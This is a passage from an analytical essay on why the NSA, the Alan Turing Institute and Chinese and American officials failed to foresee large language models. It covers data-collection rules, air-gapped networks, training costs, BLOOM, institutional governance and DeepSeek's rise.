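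NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) sets out those procedures as they apply to the agency. They protect information reasonably likely to identify a specific US person, such as a name, an internet address or a bank record. The NSA may intentionally collect this information if it reasonably believes it needs it for an authorised mission and the information fits one of thirteen categories. The first category is publicly available information, which includes material the public can read online or buy by subscription. The agency presumes that a person whose location is unknown is not a US person.

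GPT-3 learned mainly from web pages, books and Wikipedia. On a plain reading, the annex did not bar the NSA from using such text, so Herrera's answer was too broad. It is accurate for intercepted messages, which the NSA has and companies lack.

The obstacles to using public text were real but weaker. Someone would have had to argue that an authorised mission required a copy of much of the web, at a time when nobody could say what the resulting model would do. The annex also requires the director or a delegate to approve any collection that raises "special circumstances" because of the volume or sensitivity of the US-person information in it, and to weigh possible harm, unfairness and embarrassment to Americans. After Snowden's 2013 disclosures, a director would also have considered the risk of embarrassing the agency. A cautious general counsel would probably have advised against collecting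 the text, and an engineer who heard that advice would remember it as a ban.

Retention makes matters worse. The NSA has limited time to decide whether it may keep US-person information permanently.

| How the NSA obtained the information | Time allowed to evaluate it |
|---|---|
| It meant to collect information about a US person | Up to 5 years |
| By accident, while targeting someone in the United States | Up to 5 years |
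| By accident, while targeting someone abroad | Up to 25 years |

A senior official can extend the five-year limits by up to five more years. For material the agency cannot yet decrypt, the limit starts only when the agency has made the material readable. After that period, the agency must delete whatever does not qualify to be kept. Deleting a document from a database is simple, but a language model does not store its training documents separately. Training on each document slightly changed billions of parameters. John Beieler, the AI chief at ODNI, told Bajak that no developer can delete one item from a trained model and guarantee that the model has forgotten it.

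#### Data that nobody reads

A computer could copy a million messages, adjust a model's parameters to fit them and erase the copies without any employee seeing them. Lawyers can argue that the law starts to apply when the computer copies the messages, when it processes them or when a person reads something. The Pentagon's 1982 procedures counted information as collected only when an employee had received it for use, and electronic data only when someone had processed it into intelligible form, so an agency could hold a great deal of data that it had not officially collected.

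The Pentagon closed much of that gap in 2016. According to a notice carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, information is now "collected" when an intelligence component receives it. Machine learning has since raised a similar question. Even if the agency has clearly collected the messages, it is unclear whether a model trained on them is a stored copy, and whether typing a question into that model amounts to searching the messages.

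The agencies' lawyers gave partial answers in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024). An agency that buys a commercial model generally does not "collect" its training data. If a prompt returns information the agency did not already hold, the agency should presume it has collected that information once someone copies, saves or uses it. If an agency fine-tunes a model, or trains it further, on data it collected under Executive Order 12333, the rules on searching that data apply to every prompt.

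*The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) argues that the last rule makes no sense, because a search looks through stored records while a prompt sets off a statistical calculation. If one training document reaches its deletion date, the agency might have to delete the whole model. If sharing rules attach to the model, every user might need permission to see every document it was trained on. Feldman concludes that careful lawyers will tell agencies not to adapt models at all, which will push agencies towards commercial systems they cannot inspect. He proposes exempting models that pass tests showing they do not reveal personal information.

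Feldman's case is strong on deletion and weaker elsewhere. He acknowledges that models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, so the comparison with a database has some basis. The guidance also permits fine-tuning on covered data if the agency has an authorised purpose and follows its procedures. Feldman is predicting how nervous lawyers will read it. Civil-liberties lawyers have the opposite worry. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, contends that language models are already eroding the rules that protect Americans.

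Whoever is right, the dispute is about 2024 and later. The guidance appeared nearly two years after ChatGPT, and until then agencies had not even agreed whether buying a model counted as collecting its data. That uncertainty helps to explain why they were slow to adopt language models, but not why they did not expect them, since they could read OpenAI's papers without collecting data about anyone.

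### The air gap

Most intelligence work takes place on air-gapped networks, which are physically separated from the internet. Raman told the 2023 summit that the CIA still had to work on fitting language models into such systems. Companies offered their best models only as an online service, so analysts could not reach them from classified terminals, and staff could not type secrets into a public website.

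An air gap blocks an online service much more effectively than it blocks a model, which can be copied and carried in. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. But OpenAI did not give out copies, so the agencies needed a contract, as well as powerful chips inside the secure network and a security approval. Microsoft offered GPT-4 for top-secret networks in May 2024, fourteen months after its public release, but the product still lacked accreditation. By then thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that runs several companies' models on unclassified and commercially available data outside the secret networks.

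Wang's point about stale knowledge had a similar answer. A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, but software can fetch current documents and give them to the model with the question. Researchers had published this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020. Raman described something very similar at the same summit when she talked about asking questions of a set of documents.

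The air gap was hardly an obstacle for the people whose job was to anticipate new developments. Herrera told The Record that his directorate keeps unclassified facilities, including some at universities, to watch outside research. Testing GPT-3 there would have cost little. In 2021 OpenAI charged six cents per thousand tokens for the largest version, so translating a million words cost a few hundred dollars.

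### Money

The ten billion dollars a quarter in Herrera's comparison is forty billion a year, or about two-fifths of everything the United States spends on intelligence. But Microsoft was spending it on data centres around the world that serve all its cloud customers, and it expected to recover the money from them. The figure also dates from 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Whether a lack of money stopped the NSA from building a large language model before ChatGPT depends on what such a model cost in 2020.

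Lambda, a company that rents out computers for AI, made a well-known estimate that year of the cost of training GPT-3. The training took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's V100 chip can do at most 28 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single chip would have needed 355 years, or about 3.1 million hours. At $1.50 an hour, the lowest rental price then available, that comes to $4.6 million.

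The estimate is too low for a real project because chips rarely run at their top speed, some runs fail, OpenAI trained smaller versions first, and researchers are expensive. Multiplying by ten to cover all this gives $46 million. The American intelligence budget for 2020 was $85.8 billion, or nearly $10 million an hour, so GPT-3 would have cost the agencies between half an hour and five hours of their spending.

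The government also owned the hardware. Summit, a supercomputer the Department of Energy opened in Tennessee in 2018, had 27,648 V100 chips. At top speed it could have done the arithmetic needed to train GPT-3 in under five days, and at a fifth of that speed in a little over three weeks. Scientists had other uses for Summit. The NSA has its own machines, but their size is secret.

So a shortage of money did not stop the agencies in 2020 in the way Herrera implied, but there are better versions of his argument. Congress approves an agency's budget by programme, so a manager who wanted $46 million for a text predictor would have had to take it from a colleague supporting a war. Zegart found that before 2001 nobody in the system could easily move resources to match priorities. Qualified people were also scarcer than money. GPT-3's paper lists 31 authors, few others in the world had trained anything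 nearly as large, and the NSA could consider only those who could get a clearance and would accept a government salary.

This reason also becomes more accurate every year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and companies' spending has climbed steeply since. By 2024, when Herrera spoke, it was reasonable to say that only the largest technology companies and a few governments could stay at the frontier, but he was using 2024 costs to explain what happened in 2020.

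### BLOOM

A public body did help build a model of GPT-3's size, which tests the claim more directly. BLOOM, released in July 2022, has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. It was trained from March to July on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in Jean Zay, a supercomputer that belongs to the French state's research system. France's national research centre and its supercomputing agency gave the computer time, worth about €3 million.

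Early in 2021 Hugging Face, a company founded in New York by French entrepreneurs that runs a website for sharing AI models, approached the managers of the French supercomputers. The project that followed, BigScience, drew in more than a thousand researchers, mostly volunteers, from dozens of countries.

BLOOM shows that a government could have paid for such a model. It also weakens the argument from data, though less decisively. The project trained a very large model on web text even though France applies the European Union's personal data law, which is stricter than most American rules for companies. But French researchers do not spy on anyone, so nobody would have regarded their dataset as a surveillance file.

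In other respects BLOOM supports Herrera. It came two years after GPT-3 had shown that the method worked, and it roughly matched the original GPT-3 on English tests while trailing newer commercial models. An intelligence agency could not have recruited a thousand foreign volunteers. BLOOM also wasn't designed for an agency's needs. BigScience chose its languages partly by what its members could speak, so the model covered Arabic, Chinese and Urdu but not Russian, Persian or Korean.

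A start-up had the idea that a large language model was worth building, and the public institutions approved its good proposal and supplied the computer. This is some evidence that the problem in public bodies was that they failed to notice the opportunity. It also suggests a modest remedy, since the French managers were approachable and had computer time to give away.

### Automating the work that already exists

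Herrera's account of AI as automation follows a long tradition at the NSA and describes well what the agency wants. He told The Record that his researchers choose problems by working alongside analysts, so that they "could feel the pain", and then build tools that make the analysts' lives easier. He also runs a mailing list called Scientist on Call, which lets any analyst ask a group of scientists a question.

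Asking analysts what they lack is a good way to find out which tools they need, but a bad way to learn that a machine will soon do many kinds of work at once, because analysts don't ask for such a machine. Mission framing had narrowed the state's language programmes in the same way for thirty years. After ChatGPT, officials still thought first of familiar tasks, and Wang and Raman both proposed using AI for drafts and summaries. Grunspan, the exception, wanted to give AI to every officer in every job, technical or not, and let them find the uses, which is closer to how the public had discovered what ChatGPT could do.

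The habit continued into September 2026, when the NSA's cybersecurity chief said AI would let analysts finish tasks that take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

There is a respectable defence of this outlook. The NSA's job is to produce intelligence, not to invent general-purpose machines. If American companies spend tens of billions on language models and then sell access to them, the agency gets the benefit for a tiny fraction of the cost. On that view, the surprise delayed its adoption of a tool by perhaps a year or two, which is better than spending a decade trying to compete with Google. Herrera drew the same contrast when he told MeriTalk that language models are expensive to make and very cheap to use.

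But he meant it as a warning. If models are cheap to use, criminals and foreign services can use them too. He mentioned better phishing messages and faster discovery of software flaws. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT, the NSA's director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI security centre to help protect American systems (Fortune, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). An agency like the NSA exists to give defenders a head start, which they lose if they learn about a cheap new weapon at the same time as the attackers. So the delay mattered more than the argument in the agencies' defence suggests, though nothing public shows that it caused a particular breach.

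### Can an agency foresee what it does not build?

An agency needed much less to foresee language models than to build one. It needed a reader who understood the scaling laws, a small budget for trying each new model, and a superior willing to listen. The Georgetown researchers who later joined the White House staff had none of the NSA's computers and had trained no frontier model, yet they saw in 2020 that compute would matter most. On this evidence, data rules and a lack of money explain almost none of the agencies' surprise.

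The opposing argument starts from Cohen and Levinthal's finding that organisations understand outside research because they do related research themselves. People who train large models learn things that are published late or never. OpenAI, for example, knew about GPT-4 before outsiders did. The BLOOM team had just begun training when DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in March 2022. They could see at once that their model was too large for its data, so they added 25 billion tokens to the end of the run. An official who had only read about language models might have taken months to see why that paper mattered.

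However, decades of related work did not help the NSA or most of the language researchers in the 2022 survey, who doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough. Building the wrong thing, or building it at only one size, can reinforce a wrong belief, as it did for the CIA's physicists in 1949.

The useful experience came from training the same model at several sizes and giving every version the same wide range of tests. Anyone who did this saw the scores rise together as the models grew. It did not require a frontier model. Even the largest model in OpenAI's scaling study, trained on the most text, would have taken only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly $3,000 at Lambda's ideal price. A hundred such runs would have cost $300,000, or perhaps a million dollars after the usual waste. An agency worried about Americans' privacy could have trained on published books and foreign newspapers.

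"We could not have built it" is a fair answer to WIRED's question, at least for the models of 2023 and later. But the NSA could have built enough to understand what others were building, and the obstacle to that was a lack of attention. Someone had to think that a program for predicting the next word deserved a small team, and the way the agency chose problems gave nobody a reason to propose one.

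By May 2024 the CIA was trying out every major generative model and committing to none, its chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, told Bajak. He said this was partly because the models kept overtaking one another. The NSA moved in the same direction, and by August 2026 it was asking for access to all AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

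## 2015–2026: the Alan Turing Institute, a similar surprise without secrecy

Clearances, secret networks and rules on Americans' data set the NSA apart from other employers of mathematicians. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had almost none of these constraints. It is a charity funded largely by public money that works through universities and publishes most of its research. ChatGPT still caught it unprepared, so secrecy and data rules cannot fully explain what happened at the NSA.

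### A national institute made of universities

In the 2014 Budget the chancellor, George Osborne, promised £42 million over five years for a data science institute. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of Britain's university research in those fields, was responsible for creating it. More than 20 universities competed, and EPSRC chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick. The institute was founded in 2015 and has its headquarters in the British Library in London. In 2017 the government added AI to its remit.

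*How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay on Alec Muffett's blog, is the fullest critical history. Its tone is hostile and most of the insiders it quotes are anonymous, but the official review discussed below also found fault with the governance. Turing fellows kept their university posts and often spent no more than a couple of days a week at the institute. The five founding universities held most of the board seats and had veto rights. They also contributed money and expected to get it back as grants. In 2019 they contributed £5 million and received £9.8 million, while the newer member universities contributed £8 million and received less than £4 million.

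One former employee described the fellows as "sole traders" with little incentive to collaborate. The institute also sold its services, forecasting demand for British Airways flights and improving game recommendations for Samsung. Its staff bid for grants and served clients, but apparently nobody had the job of following what OpenAI and DeepMind were doing.

### What the institute wrote about language models

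In December 2022 the AI Council, a panel that advised the government, wrote that the Alan Turing Institute was already consulting companies and public bodies through a "Foundation Model programme". (Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many purposes, and language models are the best-known kind.) The essay on Muffett's blog is therefore probably too strong in claiming that the institute's output did not mention language models at all until early 2023. But the programme had little visible effect on the institute's plans. The institute published its 66-page strategy, *Turing 2.0* (2023), four months after ChatGPT's release, and the essay counts a single reference to large language models in it. The strategy organised the institute's work around defence, the environment and health care.

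Anyone in London could have found the evidence. In 2019, the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth covered language models in their widely read *State of AI Report*, and British newspapers reported OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. DeepMind, which published the Chinchilla result in March 2022, has offices a short walk from the Institute's headquarters in the British Library.

Many senior British computer scientists had made their names in other methods, such as logic-based AI and probabilistic modelling, and regarded deep learning as a flashier version of the neural networks of the 1980s. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor, directed the institute's research on the foundations of AI from 2022 to 2024. In 2023 he described language models as "prompt completion", which is what a mobile phone does when it suggests the next word. He was right about the mechanism but, like many specialists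 in the American language programmes, underrated what a very large model could do with it.

### The charge and the replies

In June 2023 Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, issued a joint report on AI policy, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023). It charged that the government's advisory channels had noticed neither transformers, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017, nor large language models "until ChatGPT was headline news". The report blamed the kind of expertise the government relied on, arguing that neural networks had been out of favour in Britain until about ten years earlier, so senior professors of AI were often not experts in the AI that now mattered. It compared these professors to the biochemists of the 1940s, whose approach to studying life gave way to molecular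 biology in the 1950s. The report called on the government to dissolve the AI Council, wind down the institute's functions and fund a new national laboratory called Sentinel.

Martin Goodson, then at the Royal Statistical Society, was harsher that year and called the institute "at best irrelevant" to the development of modern AI in Britain.

Sir Adrian Smith, the institute's director, dismissed the "ill-informed comments" in the Blair and Hague report and complained that its writers had not sought a wide range of opinions, Times Higher Education reported. He said the government needed a trusted adviser on AI more than ever and that the institute was uniquely placed to be one. Elsewhere he listed the briefings, training and roundtables it had provided. Neither reply includes an example of the institute warning ministers about language models before November 2022, which would have answered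 the report's charge.

The institute's senior researchers made a better argument, that it was unfair to single them out because language models had surprised the whole world. "Hindsight is a wonderful thing," Wooldridge said. The forecasting record of 2022 largely supports him.

By September 2023, though, the Alan Turing Institute was telling a House of Lords inquiry in written evidence that language models had interested AI researchers "for years prior to ChatGPT's launch". Jean Innes, its incoming chief executive, said much the same in person, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The two defences are compatible if researchers knew about the models and misjudged how useful they would become. But a national institute that had known about them for years was well placed to tell the government, even without predicting ChatGPT.

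The Lords had also asked how language models would develop over the next three years. The institute did not anticipate a major technological breakthrough, apart from combining language with images and other kinds of data, though it added that such predictions are notoriously difficult. In September 2026, as the three years ended, OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The institute had rightly warned that nobody could predict what larger models would do. But its statement that "we do not understand how scaling works in practice" was incomplete, because it left out the scaling laws, which an official could have used for planning.

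Hogarth had written about language models in 2019 and, like the Georgetown researchers, had drawn the right conclusion from published work. When he sat beside Innes at the hearing, he chaired a new government taskforce that later became Britain's AI Security Institute. He told the Lords that the compute used for a single model had grown 100-million-fold in ten years and might grow up to another million-fold in the next ten. Asked whether AI was overhyped or underhyped, he said underhyped, because people do not think intuitively in exponentials.

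### The AI Council's memo

The best evidence in the official advisers' favour is a three-page draft memo, the AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022). It dates from December, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but its example of a successful system is GPT-3 and it never mentions ChatGPT. So at least some of the council's members had been following the technology for a while.

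The council told ministers that Britain was behind and risked handing "the keys to a strategically significant technology to overseas companies". It expected companies' investment to keep improving the models quickly and noted that British academics lacked the technology giants' computing power. It also listed threats that might emerge in two to five years. Someone could train a model to find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them. A hostile state could use one to search everything ever written on the web for clues to undercover agents' identities. Either threat would have been major news to GCHQ or the NSA. Models' later scores on the Cybench hacking test bore out the software threat.

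This only partly answers Blair and Hague. The council had left language models out of its 2021 roadmap for British AI, although GPT-3 was already public. The memo also lacked the precision Erik Dahl associates with successful warnings. It asked the government to "examine the options" and develop a plan, but proposed no budget or size of computer. In April, a subgroup under Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, followed it up with a longer briefing, the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). The government launched its taskforce the same month with £100 million. By September, Lawrence was speaking of the council in the past tense.

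### The official review

EPSRC had meanwhile asked an independent panel to judge the institute's first five years. The panel worked from May to December 2023, and EPSRC published the panel's report, *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute*, in spring 2024. The review found "strong evidence" of high-quality research, praised the institute's research engineers and recommended at least £15 million a year in core funding. It also raised concerns about governance, strategy, relations with other organisations, financial management and day-to-day effectiveness. Financial oversight was too weak to show how the institute spent all its public money. The panel made funding conditional on a new governance structure, a clearer account of what the strategy would achieve, a business plan and a five-year financial plan.

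One finding was that nobody had defined the institute's role towards government, including whether it should give advice or carry out commissioned research, though Smith had called it the government's natural adviser a few months earlier. If neither the institute nor the ministries knew that warning was the institute's job, this was another of the contingencies Schelling had in mind.

The panel assessed the quality of the programme, the vision, the leadership and the added value, but not foresight. Its executive summary never mentions language models, although it was written in the year after ChatGPT's release.

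Innes welcomed the report and replied that the institute had already rewritten its constitution. EPSRC accepted the conditions. The institute received £100 million over five years, or £20 million a year, well above the panel's minimum.

### Ministers, staff and the turn to defence

Despite the funding, scores of employees signed a letter in December 2024 expressing no confidence in the leadership. The following spring the institute announced that it would close or hand over almost a quarter of its 101 projects, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. Innes argued that an institute founded for data science had to modernise because AI had advanced so far.

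In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's board asking it to shift its focus to national security, defence and "sovereign capability", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. Lord Vallance, a fellow minister, later told Parliament that the institute's portfolio was still too broad (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025)). The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up" (UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025)).

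Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. In mid-August the institute agreed to "step up" its defence work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Staff complained to the Charity Commission of a "toxic internal culture". Chalmers (2025), in UnHerd, attributed the complaint to people whose projects the institute had cut. He placed the deeper blame on the ministers of 2010 to 2015, who had handed science policy to universities and research councils instead of building up the state's own expertise. Innes resigned within weeks, and Kyle lost the technology post in a September reshuffle.

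UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body to which EPSRC belongs, carried out the institute's next assessment. In April 2026 its reviewers again found the science excellent but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* mainly recommends a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". The chair, Doug Gurr, had left days earlier to lead the competition regulator. George Williamson, who had run the government unit that builds devices for Britain's spy agencies, took over as chief executive in May. In July the government abolished the department that had been pressing the institute to change.

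Williamson told The Guardian in October that Britain needed some AI that it could use without anyone's permission. Four months earlier, the US government had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Williamson said the institute could not match the budgets of the big laboratories but could build smaller, nationally owned models (interview summarised in Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head*).

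Two weeks later the institute advertised for a scientist to lead this work, on a salary of £96,000 to £115,000. The advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, describes language models as "becoming a matter of national importance". The AI Council had told ministers much the same almost four years earlier. On 30 November reviewers found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

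These reforms may give the institute a clearer purpose, but they were not designed to prevent another surprise. With a clear defence mission, its researchers will know which problems to work on, but the NSA already had such a mission and was still surprised. The new post also involves classified work, which brings some of the barriers that cut agencies off from outsiders.

### Which causes the NSA shared

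Critics and defenders of the institute have offered four main explanations for its failure: academic incentives, dispersed universities, a mission of social benefit and a shortage of compute.

The Institute's academic character partly explains its surprise. Fellows advanced by publishing papers and winning grants, in a profession where few people believed in scaling. The NSA's staff did not depend on grants, but the American state took much of its advice, including JASON's, from the same profession.

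Dispersing researchers across universities hurt the institute's ability to respond to AI progress more than its ability to foresee it. A part-time fellow who understood GPT-3 could return to Edinburgh without sharing that knowledge, and the institute had no central team to test each new model. Dispersal also gave the institute outside contacts that the NSA lacked. Research on insular teams suggests these should have helped, but they were mostly with other universities rather than with the few frontier AI laboratories. Even in 2025, only one of the 25 people on the institute's three advisory boards worked for a frontier AI company.

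The essay on Muffett's blog favours a third explanation, that a preoccupation with ethics and social benefit made the institute "the police officer, not the innovator". This describes the institute's publications better than it explains the surprise, because an institute interested in the harms of AI had a special reason to study language models in 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

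Compute limited what the institute could build. A project like GPT-3, realistically estimated at $46 million, would have consumed most of its founding grant, worth about $54 million at 2020 exchange rates. Macon-Cooney and colleagues estimated that in 2026 the whole British state would have only about as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. The institute could not afford to compete with OpenAI but, like the NSA, it could easily have afforded to train small models and test GPT-3.

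| Possible cause | Turing Institute | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and clearances | Only in its defence work | Yes |
| Special rules on intercepted data | No | Yes |
| Part-time staff with other employers | Yes | No |
| Too little money to build GPT-3 in 2020 | Yes | No |
| Work chosen to suit existing tasks and clients | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody clearly responsible for warning about language models | Yes | Apparently |

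The last two rows are the best candidates for a common cause. They also fit the BLOOM project, where a start-up had to bring the idea to the French state. But two institutions are a small sample, and forecasters and professors everywhere shared part of their surprise. The comparison shows that an institution can be surprised without secrecy, but secrecy may still have added to a failure at the NSA that would have happened anyway.

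The institute's defence and security programme makes it harder to draw a simple conclusion about openness. It is the least academic part of the institute because it has its own team and research agenda and works closely with the intelligence agencies. A security researcher at Google DeepMind called its policy centre "the best bit of Turing". Its admirers credit its clear purpose and regular attention to frontier research, but they cite no warning from it before ChatGPT.

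## 2023–2025: China is surprised by ChatGPT, and Washington by DeepSeek

Gilbert Herrera cited the rules on Americans' data as one reason the NSA could not have built a large language model. China is a rough test of that reason, because Executive Order 12333 does not bind Chinese laboratories and China's personal information law, in force since November 2021, leaves the state wide latitude. A year and a half before ChatGPT came out, a state-backed institute in Beijing had also announced a model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3.

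### Wu Dao

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a research institute that the science ministry and the city government helped set up in 2018. On 1 June 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a text and image model with 1.75 trillion parameters, and reported that the model matched or beat the best published results on nine tests.

That parameter count made Wu Dao 2.0 look more advanced than it was. The model was a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the network into blocks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. Unlike GPT-3's developer, its developer could raise the count by adding experts, without using much more compute.

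Still, BAAI had seen that model size mattered and acted on it within about a year of the GPT-3 paper, which is more than the public record shows for any American intelligence agency. In April 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, named BAAI as one of three organisations at the forefront of the field, alongside Google and OpenAI with Microsoft. He added that the gap between leaders and followers was almost always "measured in months, not years", according to JW Insights' *Microsoft president says China’s companies will become close rival of ChatGPT*.

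Unlike BAAI, OpenAI had trained its model further on people's ratings of its answers, which made the model much better at following instructions, and had then let the public talk to it.

### What Beijing said

In February 2023, China's minister of science and technology, Wang Zhigang, said at a press conference that "ChatGPT is very hot indeed." Chen, who reported the remark from Beijing, wrote that the government saw such systems as an ethical challenge as well as a technical advance. On 5 March, as China's annual parliamentary session opened, Wang attributed ChatGPT's success to its combination of "big data, strong computing power, and strong algorithms" (CCTV+'s *China-Minister Interviews/Artificial Intelligence* (2023)). Ben Buchanan had named the same three ingredients at Georgetown in 2020.

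Wang singled out the chatbot's ability to answer in real time, which he called "very difficult to achieve", the South China Morning Post (2023) reported. He also said that China had done a lot of planning and research in the area. He explained why that had not been enough by comparing the work to football, where everyone dribbles and shoots but it is not easy to be as good as Messi (Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023)).

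By the summer his deputy, Wu Zhaohui, was predicting that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution". But the account of his speech that CSIS translated is titled *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, so he had not simply moved the ministry's bets to language models.

None of these officials said outright that ChatGPT had surprised them, but ministers rarely admit this. Events around them are stronger evidence of surprise. Chinese developers built ways to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not offer in China, and the authorities reportedly shut these workarounds down. The big technology companies rushed out rivals, and Baidu, the search company, presented its Ernie Bot in March.

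### The test of the data explanation

Before ChatGPT, many experts expected China to win in AI because its huge population supplied personal data for training, which they saw as an inherent advantage (Fortune, 2023). Yuan (2023), in *Why China Didn’t Invent ChatGPT*, writes that a few years earlier China also had skilled scientists, eager entrepreneurs and supportive policies.

These experts were thinking of the wrong data. Records of purchases, payments and faces help a company recommend products or recognise people, but a language model needs enormous quantities of good prose, which the public web supplies. Even an institution with no privacy rules would have gained little from its citizens' payment records for training one, and GPT-3 did not need anything like the NSA's intercepts.

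The test is loose, because China differed from the United States in other ways that could have offset an advantage in data. The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* (2023) names domestic censorship, regulation and American export controls. The export controls cannot explain why no Chinese laboratory released something like ChatGPT first, since they began only weeks before its release. Censorship may explain more, because a company that answers to the authorities for every sentence its chatbot writes has good reason not to open it to the public, and doing so was half of what OpenAI did. China's experience therefore shows that freedom from American data rules was not enough to produce or foresee ChatGPT, but it can't show that the rules didn't hinder the NSA.

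Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund manager in Hangzhou, had founded an AI company called DeepSeek in the summer of 2023. In July 2024 he offered a less comfortable explanation, telling a Chinese business publication that the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, not the year or two that people talked about.

### What anyone could read about DeepSeek

By the end of 2024, DeepSeek had published its models' parameters, which anyone could download and run, along with technical reports that described its methods in unusual detail.

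| Date | Model | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | DeepSeek LLM, 67 billion parameters | Better reasoning, coding and mathematics than Meta's Llama 2 of similar size |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | 51.7 per cent on the MATH benchmark |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, 236 billion, of which 21 billion work on each token | A price of about $0.14 per million tokens of input, when OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-4o |
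| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | 52.5 per cent on AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, against 44.6 for OpenAI's o1-preview |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on each token | 88.5 per cent on MMLU, against 87.2 for GPT-4o; about $5.6 million for the final training run |

DeepSeek's February 2024 result on MATH was higher than that of Minerva, the 540-billion-parameter Google model that had astonished forecasters in 2022 with 50.3 per cent. DeepSeek's model was about one-eightieth the size, which should have interested anyone who remembered Minerva.

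The same paper described the training method that DeepSeek later used for R1. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and each attempt gets a score. The algorithm then calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. For R1's mathematics problems, a program could check the final answer, so nobody had to write out worked solutions.

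This is how developers make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's preview followed ten weeks later, two months before the shock in Washington.

An analyst could also have checked DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure with a pocket calculator. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, some ten times as many as GPT-3. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip with slowed links that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market under the 2022 export rule. The H800 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at top speed the job needs about 0.9 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million, so the chips ran at about a third of top speed,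 which is ordinary. At the report's assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. The report also stated that this sum excluded earlier research and experiments, but most headlines a month later did not mention the exclusion.

### "Caught off guard"

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2 for OpenAI's full o1. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called R1's release a wake-up call. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the intelligence agencies had been "caught off guard" (Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025)).

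American officials had worried mostly about how China would use AI. In 2024, Mint reports, the Biden administration feared that Chinese spies and soldiers would adopt AI faster than their American counterparts, and told its own agencies to work more closely with the leading laboratories, chiefly the American-owned Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The order did not require anyone to compare these laboratories' models with DeepSeek's.

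Katrina Mulligan, who handles relations with the military and the intelligence agencies for OpenAI, one of those laboratories, described its estimate of its lead at a conference in June 2025. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials, some of them from the National Security Council, that the company was four to six months ahead of the competition. DeepSeek appeared five months later. "It was a Chinese lab," she said, and called this a jarring moment for her company, its competitors and the government (The Washington Times (2025)).

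The forecast got the date right, which is normally the hard part, but the people who made it and the people who heard it had assumed that the pursuer would be American.

### Imagination, contact or priorities

Langan Riekhof and Lin use DeepSeek as their model case. They argue that officials lacked regular contact with the researchers who had a more accurate picture of Chinese progress, and that people who watched China failed to imagine that engineers short of the best chips might find another way. Langan Riekhof has some authority on this, having supported policymakers for more than 30 years and held senior posts at the CIA and ODNI (Stanford University (2026)).

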